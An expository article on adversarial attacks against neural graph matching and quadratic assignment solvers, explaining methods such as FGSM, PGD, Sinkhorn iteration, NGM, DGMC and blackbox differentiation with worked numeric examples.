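# Adversarial attacks on learned graph matching and quadratic assignment solvers, and the defences against them

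## What do graph matching and quadratic assignment ask for, and what counts as an attack?

Graph matching is the problem of finding which node of one graph corresponds to which node of another. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs, and the edges may have weights. Biologists match the protein networks of different species, data analysts link the accounts that one person holds on two social networks, and computer vision researchers match marked points on two photographs, such as the left wing tips of two aeroplanes. The nodes have no shared names, so a matching method has to rely on resemblance. Similar nodes should match, and if two nodes are neighbours in one graph, their partners should be neighbours in the other.

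The general form of this problem is the quadratic assignment problem (QAP), which Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann posed in 1957 as a question about where to locate economic activities. Given the flow of goods between every two facilities and the distance between every two locations, the task is to assign each facility its own location so that flow times distance, summed over all pairs of facilities, is as small as possible.

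Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks for both tasks. Like image classifiers, these networks can give badly wrong answers after an adversarial attack, which is a small, carefully chosen change to their input. For a matching network, the change might be a faint pattern over a photograph, a marked point shifted by a few pixels, or some friendships added to a social network.

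### Linear and quadratic assignment

A graph is usually represented by an adjacency matrix A, which has one row and one column per node. The entry A(i, k) is the weight of the edge between nodes i and k, or 0 if there is no edge. A one-to-one matching π sends each node i of the first graph to a node π(i) of the second. It can be written as a permutation matrix X of 0s and 1s, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, where X(i, j) = 1 means that node i matches node j. If the second graph is larger than the first, the columns for its unmatched nodes contain only 0s.

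Suppose first that each possible pair has its own cost C(i, j) and that nothing else matters. Finding the cheapest matching is then the linear assignment problem:

minimise Σ C(i, j) · X(i, j) over all permutation matrices X

The standard example of linear assignment is assigning workers to tasks, which *iGraphMatch* (2021), a paper on a graph matching software package, also uses. Exact algorithms such as the Hungarian method solve the problem in time proportional to n³, where n is the number of nodes, so doubling n multiplies the work by about eight.

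Edges spoil this. Whether it is a good idea to match node i with node j now depends on where the neighbours of i go, so the costs attach to pairs of assignments and the objective becomes quadratic in X. In the Koopmans–Beckmann form there are two adjacency matrices, A and B, and the objective multiplies the weight between two nodes of the first graph by the weight between their partners in the second:

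Σ A(i, k) · B(π(i), π(k)), summed over all i and k

In matrix notation this is tr(Aᵀ X B Xᵀ). *QUADS* (Hou, Nguyen and Toh, 2026) minimises it, with flows in A and distances in B. Graph matching maximises it, because heavy edges should be matched to heavy edges, and often adds a linear term for how well the nodes agree. *Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Large (Brain) Graph Matching* (2011) treats graph matching as a special case of the QAP. The total squared disagreement between A and the rearranged second graph XBXᵀ equals ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(Aᵀ X B Xᵀ). Rearranging the nodes doesn't change the first two terms, so minimising the disagreement is the same as maximising the trace.

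Lawler's form is more general. It replaces the product of two weights with an arbitrary table of scores, the affinity matrix K:

maximise vec(X)ᵀ K vec(X)

Here vec(X) stacks the columns of X into one vector. The entry K(ia, jb) records how well the edge between i and j in the first graph agrees with the edge between a and b in the second, and the diagonal entry K(ia, ia) records how well node i agrees with node a. *Neural Graph Matching Network* (Wang, Yan and Yang, 2019) notes that the Koopmans–Beckmann score is the case in which K is the Kronecker product of the two adjacency matrices, so each entry is a weight from one graph times a weight from the other. Other choices of K do not factor this way. In the paper's tests on random points, for instance, the score for a pair of edges decreases as the squared difference between their lengths grows.

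This generality requires a lot of memory. The affinity matrix for two graphs of n nodes each has n⁴ entries, which is 10,000 for ten nodes and 100 million for a hundred. According to *BiQAP*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2025, Lawler's form is usually limited to dozens of nodes.

Nobody has found a fast general algorithm for either form. The QAP is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The travelling salesman problem is a special case in which the flows form a single ring. Hou and colleagues add that even getting within a constant factor of the lowest cost is NP-hard. The test instance nug30, with 30 facilities, was not solved until 2000, when a grid of computers did the equivalent of about seven years' work on one workstation. Hou and colleagues' solver, which splits the permutations into groups and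 discards every group whose lower bound is already too high, now solves it in 67 seconds on 16 processor cores and two graphics processors. As of November 2026, 28 instances in the standard collection QAPLIB still had no proven optimum, the smallest with 35 facilities.

Matching errors can also come from the scores rather than from this hardness. Ten nodes allow 10! = 3,628,800 matchings, and an ordinary computer can try them all. If an exact solver returns the wrong matching at that size, the scores caused the error.

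### A small change that flips the best matching

As an example, suppose two triangles each have nodes 1, 2 and 3 and edge weights w₁₂ = 3, w₂₃ = 2 and w₁₃ = 1. The score of a matching is the sum, over the three edges, of the products of matched weights. (The trace formula counts each edge in both directions, which doubles every score but does not change the ranking.) The identity matches each node with the node of the same number and scores 3·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 14. Swapping nodes 1 and 3 matches the edge of weight 3 with the edge of weight 2 and vice versa, so the score is 3·2 + 2·3 + 1·1 = 13.

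Changing two weights in the second triangle only, w₁₂ from 3 to 2.4 and w₂₃ from 2 to 2.6, lowers the identity's score to 3·2.4 + 2·2.6 + 1 = 13.4 and raises the swap's to 3·2.6 + 2·2.4 + 1 = 13.6. The other four matchings still score lower than both.

| Matching | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 14 | 13.4 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 13 | 13.6 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 13 | 11.8 |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 11 | 12.2 |
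| 1→3, 3→2, 2→1 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 10 | 10.6 |

The identity's score minus the swap's is w₁₂ − w₂₃, where both weights belong to the second triangle. The identity therefore wins by 1 at the start, and it loses once w₂₃ exceeds w₁₂. Lowering w₁₂ and raising w₂₃ by slightly more than 0.5 each is enough. The scores of these two matchings change by only 0.6 each, but two of the three nodes are now matched differently. The example involves no neural network. The jump comes from choosing the best of a finite set of matchings, and any learned system that ends in such a choice will have it too.

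### Photographs and social networks

Nearly all the research on attacks concerns one of two settings, and they differ enormously in scale.

In visual graph matching, the nodes are keypoints, such as a wheel or an ear, that annotators marked on images. The Willow ObjectClass data has 404 images in five classes, with ten keypoints per image. The Pascal VOC keypoint data has 8,702 images in 20 classes, with an average of about nine keypoints per image. A newer benchmark built from photographs of famous buildings averages up to 44. Software adds the edges, typically by Delaunay triangulation, which joins nearby points into triangles. An image network then computes features at each keypoint, the system turns the features into node and edge scores, and a solver (often a neural one, with a soft version of the permutation constraint) produces the matching.

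The measure is accuracy, which Wang and colleagues define as the percentage of correct matchings among all true matchings. Accuracy changes in large steps because the graphs have so few nodes. If two images have the same nine keypoints, a full one-to-one matching cannot contain exactly one mistake, since a misplaced node takes the place of another. The smallest possible error is therefore two wrong matches, which lowers accuracy on that pair by 22 percentage points.

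In network alignment, the graphs have thousands of nodes, and the data consist of their edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2020) uses three pairs of networks that recur in this literature: two versions of a map of the autonomous systems (separately run networks) that make up the internet, the social networks Last.fm and LiveJournal, and the 2013 and 2014 co-author graphs from the computer science bibliography DBLP.

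| Pair | Nodes | Edges | Known matched nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | 10,900 and 11,113 | 31,180 and 31,434 | 6,462 |
| Last.fm and LiveJournal | 5,682 and 17,828 | 23,393 and 244,496 | 2,138 |
| DBLP 2013 and 2014 | 28,478 and 26,455 | 128,073 and 114,588 | 4,000 |

Lawler's affinity matrix for the two social networks would have about 10¹⁶ entries, so nobody builds it. The methods instead learn a vector for each node, called an embedding, and a mapping from one network's vectors to the other's. They then pair nodes whose vectors are close after the mapping. Training uses a few known pairs. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on 10% of the known matches and tested on the other 90%.

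The study's main measure is the mismatching rate, the share of test nodes matched wrongly. It also reports Precision@30, which measures how often the true match is among the 30 top-ranked candidates. Other papers use Hits@1, the share of test nodes whose top-ranked candidate is the true match. Even without an attack, the three alignment methods in the study mismatched between 34.7% and 63.2% of test nodes, so any rise in the mismatching rate has to be compared with its own clean baseline.

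### What an attacker may do

An attack needs a budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. Without one, anyone could defeat a matcher by blacking out the photograph. For images, the common budget caps the change to each pixel. *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (Ren, Bao and colleagues, 2022) also attacks the positions of the keypoints, and through them the triangulated graph. According to its supplement, a pixel may change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and a keypoint may move by up to 8 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.

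For networks, the budget counts edges added or deleted, either as a share of all edges (usually 5%) or per attacked node. Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit of two to three edges per node, reasoning that this is below the average number of edges per node in their data, which they give as 2.9 to 13.9. But the 2.9 is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, and each edge touches two nodes, so the average node in the sparsest network has about 5.7 edges. Three changed edges are still about half that number, so the limit is a weaker guarantee of stealth than it sounds.

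Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the model has finished training and the attacker changes only its input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data from which the model learns. The distinction is clear for photographs, where training and test images are separate, but less clear in network alignment. Most alignment methods train on both whole networks, including the test nodes, and withhold only the correct matches for the test nodes, so an attacker who edits an edge near a test node has usually changed the training data too. Zhang and colleagues give this training setup as the reason poisoning is so popular in attacks on graph learning.

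Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input number to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker has no gradients and must either query the model or attack a substitute and hope that the result transfers to the target, which it often does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) discusses the finding that models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same altered image.

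The same paper introduced the simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ gets worse at producing the right answer y from the input x. FGSM moves every input number by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

They argue that so crude a step works because the input has many dimensions. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n even when ε is tiny, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

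Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and, after each one, projects the result back into the set S of permitted changes around the original input:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for that projection. Ren and colleagues' supplement sets α to 2/255 for pixels and 2 pixels for keypoints, so four steps in one direction use up the budget.

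Let the attacker's loss be the swap's score minus the identity's, which is w₂₃ − w₁₂ in the second triangle. Its gradient is −1 for w₁₂, +1 for w₂₃ and 0 for w₁₃, so FGSM with ε = 0.6 produces the weights 2.4, 2.6 and 1 used above. PGD with α = 0.2 reaches the same weights in three steps, after which the projection cancels any further movement. If all three weights of the second triangle instead shift independently by uniform random amounts between −0.6 and 0.6, the identity stops being the best matching in only about 2.8% of draws, so tests with random noise are a poor substitute for attacks.

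The loss here is linear, so one step is as good as many, but extra steps help with neural networks, which are not linear. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD, and much of the field has since treated PGD as the standard test. But their experiments used classifiers of small images and did not involve a discrete matching step or edges that are either present or absent.

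An edge is either present or absent, so an attack cannot change it by a small amount. A common solution is to let each edge take any value between 0 and 1 during the attack, run PGD on those values, and then sample from the result which edges to add and delete. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked a neural solver for logic problems this way in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*.

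### A fixed truth or a moving optimum

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the right answer y, and here matching and quadratic assignment part ways.

Suppose the two triangles describe the same three people on two messaging services, and each weight is how often a pair exchanges messages. Someone tampers with the second service and produces the weights 2.4 and 2.6. In matching, the correct answer depends on which nodes represent the same person, so no change to the input can alter it. The correct matching is still the identity, and an exact QAP solver that now returns the swap misidentifies two of the three people.

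Suppose instead that the triangles describe a planning problem and the score measures the benefit of a layout. After the change, the swap is the better layout, so a solver should return it. Returning the identity would be an error, though only by 0.2 out of 13.6, or 1.5%. In a pure QAP, the correct answer is the optimum for whatever instance the solver receives, so it can change whenever the input does.

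The optimal matching can differ from the true one even without an attacker. *BiQAP* includes a pair of images whose matching scores come from a trained network. The commercial solver Gurobi found the highest-scoring matching, but it was visibly wrong, and the correct matching scored lower. Wang and colleagues had already warned that the optimum may differ from the true matching because the observations are noisy or the scoring model is too limited. A drop in accuracy under attack therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the attacker moved the optimum away from the true matching or the solver failed to find an optimum that was still correct.

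If the true matching is held fixed, an attack can also alter the input so much that no method could recover that matching. In the triangle example, the swap fits the altered weights better than the identity does, so no method given only those weights could recover the identity. Network alignment must have a similar limit once an attacker has rewired most of a node's edges. The limit matters much less for photographs, where a person can still find the wing tip after a change of 8/255 per pixel. A drop in accuracy on images is therefore better evidence of a defect in the solver than an equal drop on bare graphs.

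Geisler and colleagues redefined attacks on optimisation solvers to account for the fact that changing the input can change the correct answer. Attacks on image classifiers use changes too small to notice and assume that the label stays the same. In an optimisation problem, an altered instance is still a valid problem however large the change, so the attacker must compare the solver's output with the solution to the new instance. An attacker who kept the old solution as the reference would count a solver as fooled even when it had correctly returned a new optimum. But finding the new optimum of a QAP is NP-hard, so a fair attack needs changes whose effect on the optimum can be proved in advance.

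The budget also now measures how far the altered instance is from the kind the solver was trained on, instead of protecting the label. They conclude that a sufficiently expressive solver could in principle be both accurate and robust, because the right answer is always well defined here. Many image classifiers, by contrast, lose some accuracy when they gain robustness.

Such solvers are measured by their optimality gap, which is the difference between the cost of the returned solution and the optimal cost, divided by the optimal cost. If no optimum has been proved, the cost of the best known solution replaces the optimal cost. Learned QAP solvers have a high gap even without an attack. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (2026) compared methods on 14 classes of QAPLIB instances with 12 to 64 facilities, and the best neural methods had a mean gap of 26.4%.

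## How does a neural network learn through a discrete matching solver?

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of training examples, backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It does this by working backwards through the network and multiplying the derivatives of successive steps. The training software then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. FGSM and PGD need the same derivatives, extended to the input. In a matching network, one step is choosing a permutation, and that step has no useful derivative. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, and the method used affects how easily an attacker can find a harmful change.

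### From two photographs to a permutation

In visual graph matching, the computation usually begins with VGG16, an image network already trained to classify photographs. *Learning Combinatorial Embedding Networks for Deep Graph Matching* (Yan, Wang and Yang, 2019) passes both photographs through the same copy of VGG16 and reads a feature vector at each keypoint from two of its layers. Keypoints rarely fall exactly on a layer's output grid, so the method interpolates between the surrounding grid points. Delaunay triangulation adds edges between the keypoints. A graph neural network then updates each node's vector several times by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. Network alignment has no photographs, so the computation begins with node features or the edges themselves.

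These vectors give the scores in the affinity matrix, though some designs compute scores only for node pairs. After the solver chooses a permutation, a loss function compares it with the true one.

The choice of loss affects how accurately a network learns to match. GMN, an earlier deep matcher, averaged the positions of all candidate keypoints, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and used the distance from that average to the correct position as its loss. Yan and colleagues show a case in which the correct ear of an animal received a probability of only 0.05, yet this loss was as low as 0.070 because wrong candidates on both sides averaged out near the correct position. In the same case, their own loss was 5.139. It is a cross-entropy that penalises low probabilities for correct pairs and high probabilities for wrong ones. Replacing only the loss in GMN raised its accuracy on Pascal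 VOC from 55.3% to 57.9%.

### Where the gradient disappears

In the earlier example of two triangles, the identity is the best matching as long as w₁₂ exceeds w₂₃ in the second triangle. The number of wrongly matched nodes is therefore 0 when w₁₂ is larger and 2 when w₂₃ is larger. In both cases, a slight change to the weights doesn't change the number, so the gradient is zero. The number jumps where the two weights are equal, so the gradient doesn't exist there.

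Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, stress that the main difficulty is that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is zero, so it carries no information. FGSM fails for the same reason, because the sign of 0 is 0 and the attack returns the original input. The matcher is still vulnerable to other attacks. The attack on the triangles worked because its loss was the difference between two scores, which doesn't pass through the solver.

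The papers that introduced the methods below did not test them against an attacker, so the implications for attacks described here are inferred from the methods' equations.

### Sinkhorn iteration

The most common remedy replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. Sinkhorn iteration starts from a table of positive scores, divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Here is a case with two nodes in each graph:

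| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows by their sums | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Divide columns by their sums | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.385, 0.714 |
| Rows again | 0.683, 0.317 | 0.350, 0.650 |
| Columns again | 0.661, 0.328 | 0.339, 0.672 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |

In the limit, every row and column sums to 1, as in a permutation matrix, but the entries are fractions. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic. Each step divides by a sum, so backpropagation can pass through all of them. Yan and colleagues train on this soft matrix and use the Hungarian algorithm only at test time, to convert it into a discrete matching.

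For two nodes, the limit can be found from the ratio M₁₁M₂₂ / (M₁₂M₂₁), which is 4 here and doesn't change when a row or column is rescaled. If the limit has p on the diagonal and 1 − p elsewhere, then p² / (1 − p)² = 4, so p = 2/3.

Matching networks usually obtain positive entries by taking exp(s/τ), where s is a raw score and τ is a small constant called the temperature. Let Δ = s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁, the identity's total score minus the swap's. Then:

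p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / 2τ))

So the four scores affect the soft permutation only through Δ, the gap between the two matchings' total scores. The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p) / 2τ, which is largest at a tie and shrinks as the gap grows. With τ = 0.005, the value in Yan and colleagues' network, the slope is 25 at a tie, about 0.005 at a gap of 0.1, and about 10⁻¹¹ at a gap of 0.3.

This fading affects FGSM only when rounding turns the gradient into exactly 0, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. At a gap of 0.3, p rounds to 1 in single precision. An attack may then stall on a confident match and make the network look robust, although a larger change in the same direction would have flipped the match. To avoid this, the attacker can raise τ while computing gradients, or attack Δ directly, and then check the result on the unmodified network.

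Training can also suffer from vanishing gradients. When Rolínek, Swoboda and colleagues (2020) tried Sinkhorn iteration in their own system, in *Deep Graph Matching via Blackbox Differentiation of Combinatorial Solvers*, it worked well only after they raised a small constant that guards against division by zero from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. They suspect that gradients vanished at the smaller value.

### PCA-GM: putting the edges into the nodes

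Sinkhorn iteration handles only linear assignment. PCA-GM, Yan and colleagues' network, makes this sufficient by writing the edge information into the node vectors beforehand.

In a within-graph layer, each node's new vector is a transformed copy of its old one plus the average of its neighbours' transformed vectors. After two such layers, a node's vector reflects its neighbours' neighbours as well. A cross-graph layer between the two within-graph layers computes a provisional soft permutation and gives each node a weighted average of the vectors of its likely partners in the other graph. The final score for nodes i and j is hᵢᵀQgⱼ, where h and g are the node vectors in the two graphs and Q is a learned matrix. Two graphs of ten nodes need 100 of these scores instead of an affinity matrix with 10,000 entries.

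On Pascal VOC, accuracy was 41.9% with no components trained on matching data and 54.8% after VGG16 was trained on it. Adding within-graph layers raised accuracy to 62.1%, and the full network reached 63.8%. The image features contribute a great deal to accuracy, and a pixel attack changes them directly.

PCA-GM gives a white-box attacker a differentiable path from the loss to the pixels, apart from the fading described above. Later experiments attacked it, as well as the network NGMv2, in exactly this white-box setting. The scoring formula also suggests which keypoints to choose. For two nodes in each graph, the gap between the identity and the swap is:

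Δ = (h₁ − h₂)ᵀ Q (g₁ − g₂)

If two keypoints in one image have nearly the same vector, the gap is close to zero, however distinct their partners are. A car's two wheels, or an animal's left and right ears, are likely to have such similar vectors. The attacker only has to move the two vectors past each other. Because of the cross-graph layer, altering one photograph also changes the node vectors of the other.

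### NGM: a graph of candidate pairs

PCA-GM needs the two separate graphs, but some QAP instances come only as an affinity matrix. Wang and colleagues built the neural graph matching network (NGM) to work on that matrix directly.

NGM treats the affinity matrix as an association graph, which has one vertex for each candidate pair. The two triangles give nine vertices, from 1→1 to 3→3. Two vertices are linked if both pairs can belong to the same one-to-one matching and the affinity between them is positive, so 1→1 is linked to 2→2 but not to 1→2. The link's weight is the affinity, which is 3 · 3 = 9 for 1→1 and 2→2. The network then treats matching as a classification task and labels each vertex as matched or unmatched.

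Each layer updates a vertex's vector from its previous vector and those of its neighbours, weighted by affinity. NGM also runs Sinkhorn iteration inside every layer and appends each vertex's entry in the resulting soft permutation to its vector, so that the one-to-one rule affects every layer and not just the output. A final round of Sinkhorn iteration produces the output. If the true matching is known, the loss is the same cross-entropy as in PCA-GM. For QAPLIB, Wang and colleagues instead minimise the objective vec(S)ᵀK vec(S) on the soft permutation S, so the network needs no solved examples.

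All of this is differentiable, including the dependence on K, so an attacker can compute gradients for edge weights as well as pixels. Changing one edge weight also affects many links in the association graph. In the triangle example, each weight of the second triangle enters six of the 18 links. For instance, the attack used earlier lowers the link between 1→1 and 2→2 from 9 to 7.2 and raises the link between 1→3 and 2→2 from 6 to 7.8.

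However, the gap that matters is in NGM's final step, a linear assignment on scores that the network computes from K, rather than in the original QAP objective. These scores need not rank the matchings as K does. On noisy synthetic data, Wang and colleagues found that their solvers matched nodes accurately but reached relatively low objective scores, which they attribute to the network learning to ignore noise in K. An attacker may therefore narrow the gap in the QAP objective without changing NGM's answer, or change that answer without moving the true optimum.

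On QAPLIB, the most thorough version of NGM adds random noise to its final scores 5,000 times and keeps the permutation with the best objective. It found the best solution among the tested solvers on 72 of 133 instances. This procedure should also make attacks harder, since only one of the 5,000 samples has to be good. But it relies on the objective being the right measure of success, which is true for a QAP but less reliably so for matching.

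NGMv2 keeps the solver and takes its image processing from Rolínek and colleagues, including SplineConv, a graph layer that uses the relative positions of neighbouring keypoints. Moving a keypoint now changes the scores in three ways: the features come from a different part of the image, the relative positions change, and the triangulation may gain or lose edges. The first two effects have gradients, but the change in edges is another discrete jump, so a gradient attack on keypoint positions must recompute the triangulation after each step to account for it.

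### DGMC: agreement between neighbourhoods

A matcher that compares node vectors can confuse nodes with similar surroundings. Fey, Lenssen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Graph Matching Consensus*, add a stage that looks for such mistakes. Their network, DGMC, first computes a soft matching S from the inner products of node vectors. It then repeats four steps:

1. Give every node of the first graph a random vector, as a kind of colour.
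2. Send the colours to the second graph through S, so each node there receives a mixture of the colours of its likely partners.
3. Run the same graph neural network on both graphs to spread the colours to neighbouring nodes.
4. Compare the results for each candidate pair i and j. A small learned network turns the difference dᵢⱼ into a correction to the pair's score, and the corrected scores give a new S.

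If the two graphs are identical apart from the order of their nodes and S is the correct matching, the difference is zero for every matched pair. Fey and colleagues prove this and also a converse. If every node has a unique colour and the graph network always gives different neighbourhoods different outputs, a zero difference means that S matches the surroundings of i and j exactly. This converse may fail with random colours, so DGMC draws new ones in every round.

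Fey and colleagues tested the method on random graphs of 50 or 100 nodes, deleting up to half the edges from the second copy at random. The refined matching recovered every node, while the unrefined matching got steadily worse as more edges were deleted. The result is impressive, but the damage was random, and the triangle example showed that random damage is far weaker than an attack of the same size.

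For large graphs, DGMC keeps only the top k candidates for each node before refinement. On a task that links Chinese and English entries in DBpedia, a database of facts, refinement with k = 10 raised Hits@1 from 67.59% to 80.12%. The true match was among the ten candidates for 87.47% of entries. Refinement, which uses neighbourhood agreement, cannot recover the true match for the other 12.53%. An attacker can therefore aim to push the true match below tenth place in the first stage.

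The faster version of DGMC also drops Sinkhorn iteration, partly because of vanishing gradients, and makes only the rows sum to 1. Gradients still flow, but two nodes can now be matched to the same partner. This should make a single node easier to attack. Under a one-to-one constraint, the current matching outscores the swapped one by (s₁₁ − s₁₂) + (s₂₂ − s₂₁), so a large second term can preserve the first node's match even when the first term is small. When only the rows are constrained, the first node's match changes as soon as s₁₂ exceeds s₁₁. The refinement stage may restore some of this protection, since DGMC relies on it to resolve such conflicts.

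The random colours make gradients noisy, which an attacker can counter by averaging over several draws.

### Blackbox differentiation: keeping the exact choice

Vlastelica and colleagues leave the solver as it is and change only the backward pass. Their method applies to any solver that minimises a linear cost w · y over a finite set of solutions y. The QAP's cost is quadratic, but *Unsupervised Deep Graph Matching Based on Cycle Consistency* (2023) makes it linear in the standard way, by adding a new variable for each product of two assignments.

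On the forward pass, the solver receives the costs w and returns y(w). On the backward pass, the method shifts the costs by λ times the gradient of the loss L with respect to the solution, and runs the solver again:

w′ = w + λ · dL/dy

gradient = (y(w′) − y(w)) / λ

Suppose the true matching is the identity, whose two assignments cost 1 each, and the two assignments in the swap cost 0.8 and 0.9. The solver wrongly returns the swap because its total cost is 1.7, while the identity's is 2. The loss used by Rolínek and colleagues counts the wrong assignments chosen and the right ones missed, so dL/dy is −1 for correct assignments and +1 for wrong ones. Adding λ dL/dy to the costs with λ = 0.1 lowers the identity's total to 1.8 and raises the swap's to 1.9, so the second solver call returns the identity. The gradient is then +10 for the correct assignments and −10 for the wrong ones, so gradient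 descent lowers the costs of the correct assignments and raises those of the wrong ones. With λ = 0.05, the totals become 1.9 for the identity and 1.8 for the swap, so the solver returns the swap again and the gradient is zero.

Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this formula is the exact gradient of a continuous, piecewise linear function that replaces the jumps in the loss with slopes. A larger λ extends the slopes over more of the space but makes the function follow the original loss less closely. As λ approaches 0, the useless zero gradient returns. They advise choosing λ so that the shift is about as large as the costs. They used values of about 10 to 20, and Rolínek and colleagues used 80.

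The BB-GM network reached 80.1% matching accuracy on Pascal VOC. Replacing its solver with Sinkhorn iteration lowered accuracy to 77.9%. Setting all edge costs to zero lowered it only to 78.6%, presumably because SplineConv had already put much of the geometry into the node vectors. BB-GM uses a fast approximate solver, which weakens the mathematical guarantee.

The formula gives an attacker no gradient when the solver's matching is already correct. Suppose the correct matching is the identity, with a cost of 1.7, and the swap has a cost of 2. The backward pass lowers the cost of the correct assignments further, so the second solver call returns the same matching and the gradient is zero for every λ. A standard PGD attack that reuses the training gradient would therefore do nothing to a correctly matched pair, and a careless tester might report perfect robustness.

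Applying the formula to −L solves this problem. The backward pass then raises the costs of the correct assignments, and the second call returns the swap once 4λ exceeds the gap of 0.3. A very large λ is a poor choice because the second call may return a matching with no correct pairs, which can be much harder to reach than a single swap.

The method in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues, 2022) skips the second solver call and uses −dL/dy as the gradient, as if the solver only reversed the sign of its input. On graph matching, this trained networks about as well as the blackbox method. With the loss above, the substitute gradient is never zero, even for a correct matching. A white-box attacker can use it on a network trained with the blackbox formula, because the backward pass doesn't affect the network's outputs.

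### The gap between two matchings

In each of these designs, the solver's answer changes when a wrong matching scores better than the right one. Sahoo and colleagues describe how the solver divides the space of costs into cones, one for each solution. A cost vector near the boundary of its cone is potentially sensitive to small perturbations, and even more so where many cones meet.

The distance to a boundary depends on the gap and on the number of nodes that change partners. In linear assignment, a rival matching that moves d nodes differs from the correct one in 2d entries. If an attacker could shift every score by up to ε, the solver would choose the rival once 2dε exceeded the gap. A two-node swap with a gap of 1 needs shifts of just over 0.25, while a three-node rotation with a gap of 1.2 needs just over 0.2, so the second-best matching is not always the easiest to force.

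A real attacker changes pixels or edges, and each change moves many scores. To a first approximation, changing every pixel by up to ε can reduce the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gap's gradient over all pixels. An attack should succeed roughly when this product exceeds the gap. The attacker therefore finds a close rival, backpropagates from the gap instead of from the solver's output, takes a step, and looks for the closest rival again. This procedure works the same way whichever method trained the network and needs no derivative of the solver.

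Two training methods already aim to widen the cost gap between the true matching and its rivals, although they were designed to improve generalisation and stabilise training. Rolínek and colleagues worried that their loss reaches zero even if the true matching has only a slightly lower cost than its rivals. During training they therefore add 1 to the cost of every correct assignment, so the true matching must beat a swap by more than 2 before the loss reaches zero. Sahoo and colleagues instead add random noise to the costs, which doesn't require the true matching, and obtained a similar effect on accuracy.

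Neither method limits how fast the gap changes with the pixels. A network could double the gap by doubling all its costs, but this would also double the effect of every pixel and leave the attacker's task just as hard. Sahoo and colleagues' robustness tests corrupted gradients and labels during training on a travelling salesman task. They did not attack the inputs of a trained matcher, so they don't show whether such attacks become harder.

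## How can changing a few edges break the alignment of two large networks?

In a network of thousands of nodes, many nodes have nearly the same neighbours as some other node, so the correct match is often hard to tell from a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues designed the graph matching attack (GMA) in 2020 to exploit this, and they describe it as the first attack on graph matching. GMA edits a node's edges until the node resembles many others in its network.

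### Hiding a node in a crowd

GMA represents a node by its row of the adjacency matrix, a string of 0s and 1s with one entry for every node in the network. Write vᵢ for a row in the first network and uₖ for a row in the second. The matching model learns a mapping M that minimises the average, over the known pairs, of

‖M(vᵢ) − uₖ‖²

The model mismatches a test node as soon as a wrong candidate lies closer than the right one.

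To find out where wrong candidates are plentiful, GMA uses kernel density estimation. This statistical method places a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up:

f(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1/bⱼ) · K((vⱼ − vᵢⱼ) / bⱼ)

N is the number of nodes, K is the bell curve and bⱼ is the width of the bumps in column j. The sum is large at points close to many nodes' rows. Density estimates tend to fail when there are thousands of columns, so GMA starts with wide bumps everywhere and narrows them only in columns where changing the width shifts the estimate by more than sampling noise would.

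For example, suppose five people in a social network, T and A to D, have no links to one another, but each has links to some of six popular accounts. Their rows, cut down to those six columns, are:

| Person | Links to the six accounts |
|---|---|
| T | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| A | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| C | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| D | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |

In this example, the second network contains the same five rows, and M leaves rows unchanged. The squared distance between two rows is the number of entries in which they differ. T is at squared distance 0 from its true partner and 3 from the nearest wrong candidate, B's partner. The attacker may change two of T's links in the first network. The last column below gives the density at T's row, using bumps of width 1 centred on the other four people's rows and omitting constant factors, so a person at squared distance d contributes exp(−d/2).

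| Change to T | New row | Distance to true partner | Distance to nearest wrong candidate | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Add account 1, drop account 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Drop account 2, add account 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.30 |

The density is a guide to which links to change, but T's distance from its partner is not, because any two changes make that distance 2. Of the 15 possible pairs of changes, only three cause a mismatch, three end in a tie, and nine leave T correctly matched.

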